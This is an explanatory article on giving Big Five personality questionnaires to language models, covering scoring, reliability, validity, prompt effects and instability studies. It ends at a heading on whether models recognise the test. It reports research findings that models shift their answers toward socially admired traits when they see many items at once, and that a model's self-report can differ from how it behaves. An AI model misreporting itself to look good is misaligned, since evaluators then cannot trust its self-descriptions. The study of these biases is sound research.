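# Personality questionnaires for language models, and the biases of simulated survey respondents

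## What do Big Five questionnaires measure, and why give them to a language model?

The Big Five are five broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure them mostly with questionnaires, in which people rate how well short statements describe them. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some want to describe the model itself, while others want it to answer as a particular person would, so that they can survey simulated people before, or instead of, real ones. Both groups use questionnaires whose scoring rules, quality checks and known weaknesses were worked out with human respondents.

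### Five traits from a dictionary

The Big Five traits came from the study of everyday vocabulary. Psychologists in the lexical tradition assumed that people have words for the differences between them that matter in daily life, so a dictionary should contain nearly all of those differences. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes the work that followed. Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 or so terms for lasting traits to 35 variables, largely because analysing more was impractical with the computing methods of the 1940s. Later researchers had people rated on such lists and applied factor analysis, a technique for finding groups of words whose ratings rise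 and fall together across people. In 1961 Tupes and Christal reanalysed eight samples and found the same five groups recurring. Cattell's short list might have produced that result by itself, so Lewis Goldberg repeated the exercise with 1,710 adjectives and found the five groups again.

The Big Five traits are called "big" because each is broad, summing up many narrower characteristics called facets. A questionnaire samples these facets with statements called items. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the score for the trait, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. The items below come from a 120-item questionnaire by the psychologist John A. Johnson.

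| Trait | What it covers | A forward-keyed item | A reverse-keyed item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of a person's mental life | Have a vivid imagination | Dislike changes |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, keeping to rules | Work hard | Waste my time |
| Extraversion | Sociability, energy, assertiveness, good cheer | Make friends easily | Prefer to be alone |
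| Agreeableness | Altruism, trust, sympathy, modesty | Love to help others | Insult people |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension | Worry about things | Remain calm under pressure |

John and colleagues judge that the five-factor structure replicates well in Germanic languages, but that the evidence from non-Western languages is more complicated. Openness replicates least consistently of the five. In Dutch and Italian studies, a factor closer to unconventionality or rebelliousness took its place.

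Psychologists also disagree about what a trait is. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa treat the five traits as causes of behaviour with a basis in genes and brain systems. Gerard Saucier and Goldberg claim only to have mapped the language people use to describe one another, and leave the causes open. This more modest view is easier to apply to a language model, which has no genes or hormones but was trained on text full of people describing one another.

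Most of the work on models relies on a handful of questionnaires. The IPIP-NEO, a free counterpart to the commercial NEO PI-R, has 300 items, ten for each of 30 facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, reduced it to 120 items by keeping four per facet. Other short forms drawn from the same public pool have 20, 50 or 100 items and don't measure the facets. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short phrases, such as "Is outgoing, sociable", and takes five to ten minutes. Its 2017 successor, the BFI-2, has 60 items, adds 15 facets, and renames neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness".

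### Scoring a scale

Respondents usually answer each item with a number from 1 to 5. On the BFI-2 form that UC San Diego hosts, 1 means "Disagree strongly", 3 is neutral, and 5 means "Agree strongly". To score a scale, a researcher subtracts each answer to a reverse-keyed item from 6, then averages the results with the scale's other answers.

For example, Johnson uses four items to measure friendliness, a facet of extraversion. Two are forward-keyed ("Make friends easily", "Feel comfortable around people") and two are reverse-keyed ("Avoid contacts with others", "Keep others at a distance"). Suppose someone answers 4 and 5 to the forward-keyed pair, and 2 and 1 to the reverse-keyed pair. Reverse scoring turns the 2 into a 4 and the 1 into a 5, so the scored answers are 4, 5, 4 and 5, and their mean is 4.5.

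A score near the top of the scale is high for a person only if most other people score lower. Psychologists therefore compare a score with those of a norm group. Researchers testing a language model have to choose that group, which could be adults in general, the model's users, or other models.

### Do the items hang together?

If four items all measure friendliness, people who agree with one forward-keyed item should tend to agree with the other. The usual index of this internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items, after the reverse-keyed answers have been turned round:

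α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance here means how much respondents differ from one another. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. When the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. When four items with equal variance are perfectly correlated, the variance of the total is four times that sum, so the fraction is 1/4 and alpha is 4/3 × 3/4, or 1. If the four items correlate at .5 with one another, alpha is .80. Johnson's friendliness scale had an alpha of .81.

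Longer scales are more reliable, other things being equal. In Johnson's large internet sample, the ten-item facet scales had an average reliability of .82, and the four-item versions .75. A common rule of thumb is that reliability should be at least .70. Johnson cites textbook authorities who accept .60 for short research scales but want .95 for important decisions about individuals.

A scale can have a high alpha merely because it asks the same question twice in slightly different words, which is why Johnson dropped "Don't like the idea of change" from a scale that already had "Dislike changes". Alpha is also calculated from the differences among a group of respondents. A single model that gives identical answers on every run has no variance, so the formula divides by zero. To report an alpha for a model, researchers must first create some variation, for instance by changing the instructions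 or adding randomness to the answers, and the result depends on how they do this.

### Do they measure the right thing?

Items on a questionnaire can be consistent with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the evidence that a test measures the trait it is named after, and psychologists gather it from several kinds of comparison.

*Convergent validity* is agreement between different measures of the same trait. John and colleagues report that when 829 Berkeley undergraduates filled in three Big Five questionnaires, scores for the same trait on different questionnaires correlated at .75 on average. *Discriminant validity* is low correlation between measures of different traits. Among the same students, scores for different traits correlated at only .19 on average, so the questionnaires distinguish the five traits. *Criterion validity* is the ability to predict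 something outside the questionnaire. For example, conscientious students tend to get higher college grades.

Agreement between questionnaires is the easiest of these to obtain, because a respondent with a distorted self-image can distort all three in the same way. Ratings by people who know the respondent are a harder test. John and colleagues reanalysed a large community sample in which three peers had rated each participant, and found correlations between self-report and peer ratings that ranged from .67 for extraversion down to .47 for conscientiousness. These respectable correlations support human self-reports with evidence from outside the respondent's own account. A model's self-report needs equivalent evidence, and the obvious candidate is the model's behaviour when nobody is asking about its personality.

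### Agreeing too much, and looking too good

Survey researchers worried about response biases long before language models existed. One such bias is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with items whatever their content. The standard defence is balanced keying, in which half the items are reverse-scored. Someone who answers 5 to all four friendliness items gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 after scoring, so their mean is 3, the midpoint of the scale. On Johnson's cheerfulness scale, where every item is forward-keyed, the same person gets the maximum score of 5.

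Whole traits are also unbalanced. In the 120-item questionnaire, 75 per cent of the extraversion items are forward-keyed but only 29 per cent of the agreeableness items. A respondent who chose 5 throughout would score 4.0 on extraversion and about 2.2 on agreeableness, and would look like an outgoing and rather unpleasant person even though the answers contain no information about personality. The original BFI has a similar imbalance in openness, with eight forward-keyed items and two reverse-keyed ones.

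Johnson deliberately left his scales unbalanced because he put internal consistency first and had seen little convincing evidence that response biases matter much in personality measurement. He has a fair case for adults. When John and colleagues statistically separated acquiescence from the traits in their student sample, the correlations between questionnaires hardly changed. Soto and John were more concerned. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, they point out that acquiescence inflates the internal consistency of unbalanced scales, and that it varies more from person to person among children, adolescents and adults with little schooling. They gave every BFI-2 scale equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. This disagreement is about how strong acquiescence is in humans, so it doesn't settle what happens when a language model answers.

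Researchers can also measure acquiescence directly. John and colleagues picked 16 pairs of opposite BFI items, such as "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet", and averaged the raw answers without reverse-scoring any of them. Someone who answers opposites consistently scores near 3, and someone who agrees with both scores higher.

Social desirability bias is harder to detect. People shade their answers towards what others admire, most notoriously on questions about drug use, sex or earnings. On the Big Five, according to the researchers interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), this means appearing more extraverted, more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic, and they found that models lean the same way. A post on Replication Index, a psychology blog, points out that desirability bias, unlike acquiescence, depends on what an item says. Balanced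 keying therefore does little to correct for desirability bias. A respondent who wants to seem friendly agrees with "Make friends easily" and disagrees with "Avoid contacts with others", just as a friendly person would, so the scoring cannot distinguish the two.

### The model as respondent

A base model is trained only to continue text, using a very large body of writing. An instruction-tuned model, such as most public chatbots, is trained further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant. The context window is the text the model can take into account when it produces the next word, including the user's instructions and the model's own earlier answers. If researchers clear it between questionnaire items, the model answers each item without access to the earlier ones. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word; at zero, it chooses the most probable word. A persona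 is a description of a person that the researcher tells the model to answer as, and a default model is one given no persona.

The reasons for testing models this way are largely practical. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that ordinary AI benchmarks rank models by how well they perform tasks, whereas personality tests concern typical behaviour. People increasingly use models as tutors, advisers and conversation partners, and in these roles it matters whether a model tends to be warm, cautious or easily swayed. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers in the Stanford HAI interview, adds that adjusting an assistant's personality first requires a way to measure it. None of this requires a model to have feelings or a self. Ye and colleagues use words such as "personality" for systematic patterns in a model's output and make no claim about an inner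 state behind them.

There are reasons for doubt even on those terms. Ye and colleagues raise the problem of construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait is the same thing in a model as in a person. For example, Johnson's questionnaire includes "Love large parties" and "Leave a mess in my room", but a chatbot has no parties to attend and no room, so its answers must come from something other than experience of its own habits. Contamination is another problem, because the items are freely available online and a model's training data may well include them, perhaps along with the scoring key.

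Using a model to stand in for people is a different task from assessing the model's own psychology, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that the two require different standards of evaluation. In a simulation, the researcher writes personas from details such as age, education or personality profile, and collects the answers as if from a sample of people, often called a "silicon sample". Researchers use simulations because they are fast and cheap, and because they can change a persona's age while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues see simulations as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a substitute for studies with real people.

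The same score can work for one of these purposes and fail for the other, because a description of the model has to match how the model behaves, while a simulated answer has to match what the person or population would have said. Suppose a default model scores 4.5 on agreeableness every time and is agreeable in conversation. The score describes the model well but is nearly useless for simulating a town's residents, who differ from one another. Or suppose the model is told to answer as a shy retired bookkeeper and scores 1.8 on extraversion, as the bookkeeper would. The simulation has worked, but the score doesn't show how the model will behave when someone asks it for help with a spreadsheet.

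Whether a bias counts as an error also depends on why the model is given the questionnaire. If real people describe themselves too favorably in a survey, a model simulating them has to give answers that are too favorable to the same degree, or it will get the survey result wrong. When the questionnaire is meant to describe the model itself, the same bias is an error, unless the model behaves as well as its answers suggest.

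## How is a questionnaire given to a model, and do the answers hold steady?

A person who takes the BFI reads 44 phrases in a fixed order and marks a number beside each. A researcher who gives the BFI to a language model must also decide whether to show the model one item at a time or all of them at once, whether to have it write out its answer or read the answer from its probabilities, and whether to assign it a persona. These choices affect the scores, so two teams can report different profiles for the same model.

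### One item at a time, or all at once

Putting the whole questionnaire into one prompt and asking for a list of ratings takes the least computation, but the model then rates each item with its earlier answers in the context window. Past attempts to test chatbots worked this way, and according to St John's College's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, it skewed their results because each answer built on the one before. If a model has just given "Is talkative" a 5, it is likely to give "Tends to be quiet" a low number, and the two ratings will fit together even if the 5 was arbitrary. Internal consistency then rises only because the model has kept up a pattern. Presenting many items together can also push a model's answers towards what people admire.

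Giving each item in a fresh conversation prevents this. No answer can influence another, so the order of the items makes no difference. But the full IPIP-NEO then takes 300 separate prompts, and the test no longer resembles a human session, where people remember their earlier answers, or an ordinary chat, where earlier messages remain in context.

A compromise is to present one item per turn within a single conversation. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, do this in most of their experiments. Before presenting the first statement, they tell the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation and must reply with a single digit. At most 0.35 per cent of runs contained an unusable answer.

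Item order affects some models' answers when their earlier answers are visible. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a random order, an order grouped by trait, and one that cycled through the five traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept much the same profile in all three orders, as people do, but the profiles of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted noticeably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

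### Reading the answer

A model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing one. A researcher can let the model choose an answer, or look directly at the probabilities of the five answer options. Suppose a model gives the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of .05, .10, .15, .50 and .20. At temperature zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token, it will write 4 every time. The average weighted by probability is 3.7, which also reflects the probabilities of the other answers.

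Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, but asking the same question repeatedly gives a good estimate of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes giving each item 30 times at temperature 1. For the seven models whose probabilities were available, the mean of the 30 answers correlated at .999 with the probability-weighted score.

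That near-perfect match holds because both methods use the same prompt and the same fixed scale. The methods can disagree when the model is free to write more. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the probabilities of a model's first token disagreed with the answer it then wrote, and in which forced choices differed from unconstrained replies. For instance, a model might put most of its probability on opening with "As an AI", which a researcher who compares only the probabilities of the five digits would miss.

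### Labels, wording and the order of options

Models can favour an option because of its position or its label. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) describes one check, in which every item is given twice, once with the options running from high to low and once from low to high. A model that always picks the first option will give answers at opposite ends of the scale, which average to the midpoint.

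Schwager and colleagues measured how much other incidental details affect the answers. They used five personas and the 44 BFI items, with five equivalent versions of each persona description, each item, the task instruction and the option labels. The labels were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5. Combining the versions gave 625 prompts for each pairing of persona and item, and all 625 should get the same answer.

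The Wasserstein distance between two sets of answers is how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. If a model puts all its probability on 3 under one prompt and on 4 under another, the distance is 1. Across 13 open models, the average distance between the answers to two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 to 1.05 points. Changing the instruction or the option labels usually moved the answers further than rewording the item or the persona did.

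Schwager and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in answers came from the persona and how much from differences that should be irrelevant. The persona's share grew with model size, but even in the largest models, irrelevant differences explained more than the persona on some items. These models had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the result may not hold for leading commercial models. The personas came from a general-purpose dataset and may have contained little about personality, which would lower their share of the variation.

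### Temperature

At temperature zero, a model's answers are repeatable or nearly so, but they don't show how likely the other options were. Higher temperatures reveal the spread of answers but add noise. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (r = −.59) and extraversion scores rose (r = .50), while the other three traits showed no significant trend. Answers were fairly steady up to a temperature of about 0.5 and erratic above it.

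The researchers ran each setting only once and pooled the six models, so these correlations are a rough guide. They liken the pattern to findings about creativity in people, but randomness in the answers may be partly responsible. Each BFI-2 scale has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so its score moves toward 3 as the answers become more random. Scores can therefore shift with temperature even if nothing resembling personality has changed.

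### With or without a persona

A default model tends to give the same profile when the conditions stay the same. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports very little variation across five trials under neutral conditions, but the profiles changed when the prompt described a location or an event. The changes were limited in plain models and much larger in agent systems, in which software organises one or more models to carry out tasks. In one such system, AutoGen, conscientiousness dropped sharply across several locations.

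A persona supplies the differences between respondents that most psychometric statistics require, but the scores then no longer describe the default model.

### The strongest case for the tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to show that these tests can meet the standards applied to tests of people. It later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (2025). The study covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, of which six are base models and 12 are instruction-tuned.

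The researchers gave each item in a separate prompt and ranked the probabilities of the answer options, so neither item order nor earlier answers could affect the result. To get the variation that Cronbach's alpha requires, they combined 50 short biographical descriptions, five instructions and five answer formats into 1,250 simulated profiles. One description mentions mushroom ravioli, a mother who works at a bank and a job in an animal shelter. The prompt tells the model to match the description in its response and then to rate a statement such as "I value cooperation over competition".

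Each of the 1,250 profiles answered 419 items: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, 44 from the BFI, and 75 from 11 scales of related characteristics. This gave 523,750 answers per model. Because every profile took every test, the researchers could correlate scores across tests as if each profile were a person.

Instruction tuning made the largest difference to reliability. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, had reliability figures in the mid to high .90s, while alpha for PaLM 62B, the base model of the same size, ranged from −.55 to .67. A negative alpha means that answers to items meant to rise together tended to move in opposite directions.

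The table shows how well the two questionnaires agreed for some of the models. The third column gives the average correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores for the same trait. The last column gives the average gap between that correlation and the size of the correlations between different traits, regardless of sign. A large gap means that the questionnaires distinguish the traits well.

| Model | Type | Same-trait correlation | Gap |
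|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | −.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |

Base models showed almost no agreement, with same-trait correlations between −.01 and .05. Agreement was much better in instruction-tuned models and generally improved with size. Discriminant validity was harder to achieve. Only five of the 18 models reached the gap of at least .40 that the researchers required between same-trait and different-trait correlations.

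The Berkeley students' scores correlated at .75 for the same trait and .19 for different traits, a gap of .56. GPT-4o's same-trait correlation was higher, but its gap was .48, so its scores for different traits correlated at about .42, roughly twice as strongly as the students'. Different questionnaires therefore agree very well when given to GPT-4o, but they separate the five traits less well than they do in people.

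To test criterion validity, Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether the models' trait scores were related to other characteristics as they are in humans. In humans, extraversion goes with positive emotion, neuroticism with negative emotion, agreeableness with low aggression, conscientiousness with valuing achievement, conformity and security, and openness with creativity. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly reproduced these relations. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security. Increasing model size improved these results less consistently than it improved agreement between the two questionnaires.

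These results show that a capable model, given a consistent prompt, answers related questions in related ways. They are weaker evidence of a trait, because each profile had the same instruction and answer format in every test. If one format made a model agree more often, it could raise or lower the IPIP-NEO and BFI scores together, which would increase the correlation between them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) discuss this kind of response bias in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. The 11 other scales don't remove the problem, since they are questionnaires too.

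### Shaping a trait at nine levels

Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether they could set a model's traits deliberately. They started from Goldberg's pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and a trained psychometrician added more to cover all the facets of the IPIP-NEO, bringing the total to 104 adjectives. They combined these with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to write prompts describing nine levels of each trait, from extremely low to extremely high.

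In the first experiment, the researchers varied one trait at a time. They combined five traits, nine levels and 50 biographical descriptions into 2,250 profiles, and the models answered the IPIP-NEO under each one. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the rank correlation between the requested level and the resulting score averaged at least .80. Rank correlation measures only whether the scores fall in the right order, so the researchers also measured how far scores moved between the lowest and highest levels. On the 1-to-5 scale, where the largest possible move is 4 points, the average move was 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

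The other traits mostly stayed the same. In a 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM, median openness remained near 3 while the prompts changed the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted more easily.

Setting all five traits at once was harder. The researchers asked for all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. The smallest Flan-PaLM, with 8 billion parameters, moved agreeableness only from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only trait in the prompt.

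### From questionnaires to social media posts

Besides giving questionnaires, the researchers had four models write social media status updates under the same 2,250 profiles. The models were Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. The researchers then rated the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that estimates personality from text. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. Flan-PaLM's frequent words included "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" when it was prompted for extremely high neuroticism, and "happy" and "relaxing" when it was prompted for extremely low neuroticism.

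The text also reflected the requested levels. The rank correlation between the requested levels and the ratings, averaged over the five traits, ranged from .68 for Flan-PaLM to .82 for GPT-4o. The lowest correlation for a single trait was .47, for Flan-PaLM's openness.

The comparison with people is less favourable to the models than .67 against .38 suggests. A model had the same adjectives in its prompt when it filled in the questionnaire and when it wrote the posts, and those adjectives alone could produce the correlation. Human participants aren't given adjectives to act out. The profiles also covered the full range of each trait evenly, whereas most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider range of scores usually produces a higher correlation. The experiment shows that a capable model applies a description consistently across two tasks, but not whether a default model's self-report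 predicts its behaviour. Serapio-García himself warns, in the St John's College account, that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

### What later work adds

The newest of the 18 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, and the posts came from single exchanges. Later researchers have tested longer conversations and other kinds of task. *Stable Personas* (2026) compares what models reported about themselves during an extended conversation with how strongly observers judged them to express the persona. Between turns 6 and 18, average self-report scores changed by at most 0.20 points. For personas written to be intense, observer ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the prompt. A model's questionnaire scores can therefore stay steady while it expresses the persona less strongly, perhaps because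 the persona's description is still available when it answers the questions.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) finds that models score differently on tests of capability and safety when given Big Five shaping prompts than the same models do without them. A researcher who raises or lowers one trait may therefore also change how well the model does its work.

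### Shuffling the questions 250 times

PERSIST, a framework by Tosato and colleagues, is the main challenge to the idea of a stable profile. It covers 25 open models and over two million responses to the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The central experiment presents the items one per turn, in 250 random orders, and keeps the conversation history. The temperature is zero, which removes almost all randomness from the choice of words, so differences between runs come from the order of the items.

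Tosato and colleagues reported in the first version of their study, from August 2025, that reordering alone shifted personality measurements by an average of 20 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. They dropped that figure from the version they presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, which describes the possible shifts only as large. For models with more than 400 billion parameters, they also lowered the reported standard deviation of answers to a single item, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, from above 0.4 points to above 0.3.

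A trait score can have a smaller spread than the 0.3 found on a single item. If a trait has nine items and a new order moves each of them independently, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the trait score is 0.3 divided by the square root of 9, or 0.1. If a new order moves all nine in the same direction, the errors don't cancel. A researcher comparing two models therefore needs to know the spread of the trait scores themselves.

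Larger models gave steadier answers than smaller ones. Their average scores were also more extreme, often outside the range usual in people. Tosato and colleagues point out that this may explain some of the steadiness. A model that already answers 5 to nearly every flattering item can't go higher, so its answers have less room to vary.

Keeping the conversation history greatly increased the spread of answers in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters but reduced it in the four larger models. The researchers measured this with reworded items, because question order has no effect without history. Replacing reordering with 100 paraphrases of each item increased the spread in the four larger models (p < .01) but made no clear difference in the 19 smaller ones (p = .24). These tests treat each model's 71 items as separate observations, so the significant results for large models rest on only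 four models.

Neither written reasoning nor reworded items made the answers steadier. When the researchers let further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, reason in writing before answering, the spread generally increased, because the models produced different justifications on different runs, which led to different answers. The researchers also rewrote the items for machines, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The adapted questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals, which suggests that questions about human life aren't the main cause of the instability.

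Telling a model to answer as a Buddhist monk made its answers steadier, while telling it to answer as someone with schizophrenia made them less steady. An antisocial persona changed the scores a lot but didn't significantly change their spread.

PERSIST and the study by Serapio-García and colleagues contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Serapio-García's team gave every item separately, so item order could not affect the answers. Variation between prompts also improves their statistical results, provided that related items vary together. If a change of answer format raises a model's extraversion by half a point on both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, the correlation between the two questionnaires may stay high or even rise, but an extraversion score reported from a single format will be off by half a point.

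High correlations are therefore most useful to a researcher who wants to rank personas correctly from shy to outgoing. Someone describing a default model also needs the scores themselves to be accurate, which requires testing many equivalent prompts and reporting the spread of the results. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging a persona's answers over all such prompts to cancel out incidental differences, but they haven't yet tested whether the averages come closer to real people's answers.

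### Reading traits from inside the model

Some researchers try to avoid questionnaires altogether. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, read traits from activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. For extraversion, they have the model answer a set of questions under three kinds of instruction: to be outgoing, to be withdrawn, and neutral. They average the activations for each. The step from the withdrawn average to the outgoing one gives a direction, p, and the step from the withdrawn average to the neutral one gives a second direction, n. The neutral model's position between the two extremes is:

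c = (n · p) / (p · p)

The dots stand for the dot product, which here picks out the part of n that lies along p. A value of 0 places the neutral model at the withdrawn end and a value of 1 at the outgoing end. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, rates the outgoing and withdrawn answers from 0 to 100, and the neutral score is read off between those ratings:

score = low rating + c × (high rating − low rating)

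With ratings of 20 and 90 and a position of 0.6, the score is 62.

Ma and colleagues tried this on three open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, with ten sets of prompts. The scores varied less than questionnaire scores did. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard deviation of extraversion was 2.5 points, against 10.5 on a 50-item questionnaire and 12.8 on the 120-item IPIP-NEO. The level of the scores still depended on the method. The same model's conscientiousness was 60 on the shorter questionnaire, 73 on the longer one and 88 by activations, and the experiment has no outside standard to show which is closest. The activation method also inherits any bias in the second model's ratings and needs access to a network's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial models.

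## What profile do models report, and do they answer to look good?

Chatbots mostly describe themselves as open, agreeable and calm, which is also how most people would like to be seen. This profile has at least two possible explanations. The chatbots may tend to behave that way, or they may give the answers that people admire. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing the setting of the questionnaire while keeping its items the same.

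### The usual profile

*Vibe Check* (2025) includes default scores from the Mini-IPIP, a 20-item Big Five questionnaire that each model completed 30 times. The table gives the means for three of the traits, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.68 | 4.86 | 4.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.33 | 4.56 | 3.73 |
| Agreeableness | 5.00 | 4.64 | 4.80 |

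GPT-4o scored 5.00, the maximum, on agreeableness in all 30 runs, so it chose the most agreeable option for every item. A maximum score can't distinguish a fairly agreeable model from an extremely agreeable one.

Models differ more on extraversion and conscientiousness than on the other Big Five traits. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all scored high on openness and agreeableness and comparatively low on neuroticism. Grok scored high on extraversion and conscientiousness, ChatGPT scored lower on both, and Gemini scored low on extraversion but high on conscientiousness.

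Models don't always report low neuroticism. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 22 recent models 11 questionnaires in Russian. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older test of extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna scored lowest. The language or the questionnaire may be responsible, and the researchers haven't yet repeated the work in English. The Eysenck scores also varied more between runs than BFI-2 scores did.

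### One item, then twenty

The best-known evidence that models answer to look good comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues' *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024, *PNAS Nexus*). They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, such as 1 or 20 items, and started a fresh conversation for each batch. The model saw all the items in a batch together and had to return a number for each. The researchers ran 30 trials.

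GPT-4's scores on all five traits changed with batch size, each in the direction that people admire. Batch size would not affect the scores if the answers reflected fixed tendencies.

| Trait | Batches of 1 | Batches of 20 | Shift | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +0.96 | 1.42 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −0.85 | 1.11 |
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +0.77 | 1.40 |
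| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +0.77 | 1.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.73 | 0.89 |

The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. Some shifts differ by 0.01 from the gap between the two scores because of rounding.

The last column shows each shift divided by the standard deviation of that trait in a human population, which measures how much people differ from one another. For extraversion, the shift is 0.73 points and the standard deviation implied by the reported figures is about 0.82 points, which gives 0.89. The openness shift is similar, at 0.77 points, but it comes to 1.40 standard deviations because people differ less in openness, with an implied standard deviation of about 0.55 points.

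Salecha told Stanford HAI that the effect was like talking to an average person who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extraversion. The published figures imply a slightly smaller shift. If the trait is normally distributed, someone who starts at the average and moves up by 0.89 standard deviations ends at about the 81st percentile. A move of 1.20, the average across the five traits, would take them to the 88th.

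The other models shifted in the same direction, though most shifted less. This table shows the size of the shift between batches of 1 and batches of 10, averaged over the five traits.

| Model | Average shift in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
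| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Within each family, the newer or larger model shifted more. Llama 2 shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98, an especially large difference.

Salecha and colleagues also found that shuffling the items, rewording them by hand, and varying the temperature from 0 to 1.2 made little difference. Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability check, would not have exposed the problem, because it was above .80 for every trait.

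It is less clear which of GPT-4's two profiles is biased. Its answers to single items lie between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the midpoint on everything. This could be a candid self-description or just a habit of choosing the neutral option when there is little to go on. If GPT-4 is in fact helpful and even-tempered with users, the flattering scores may describe it better. The experiment shows that scores move in the admired direction when the model sees more items at once, but it doesn't establish that the single-item answers are the true ones.

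### Do the models recognise the test?

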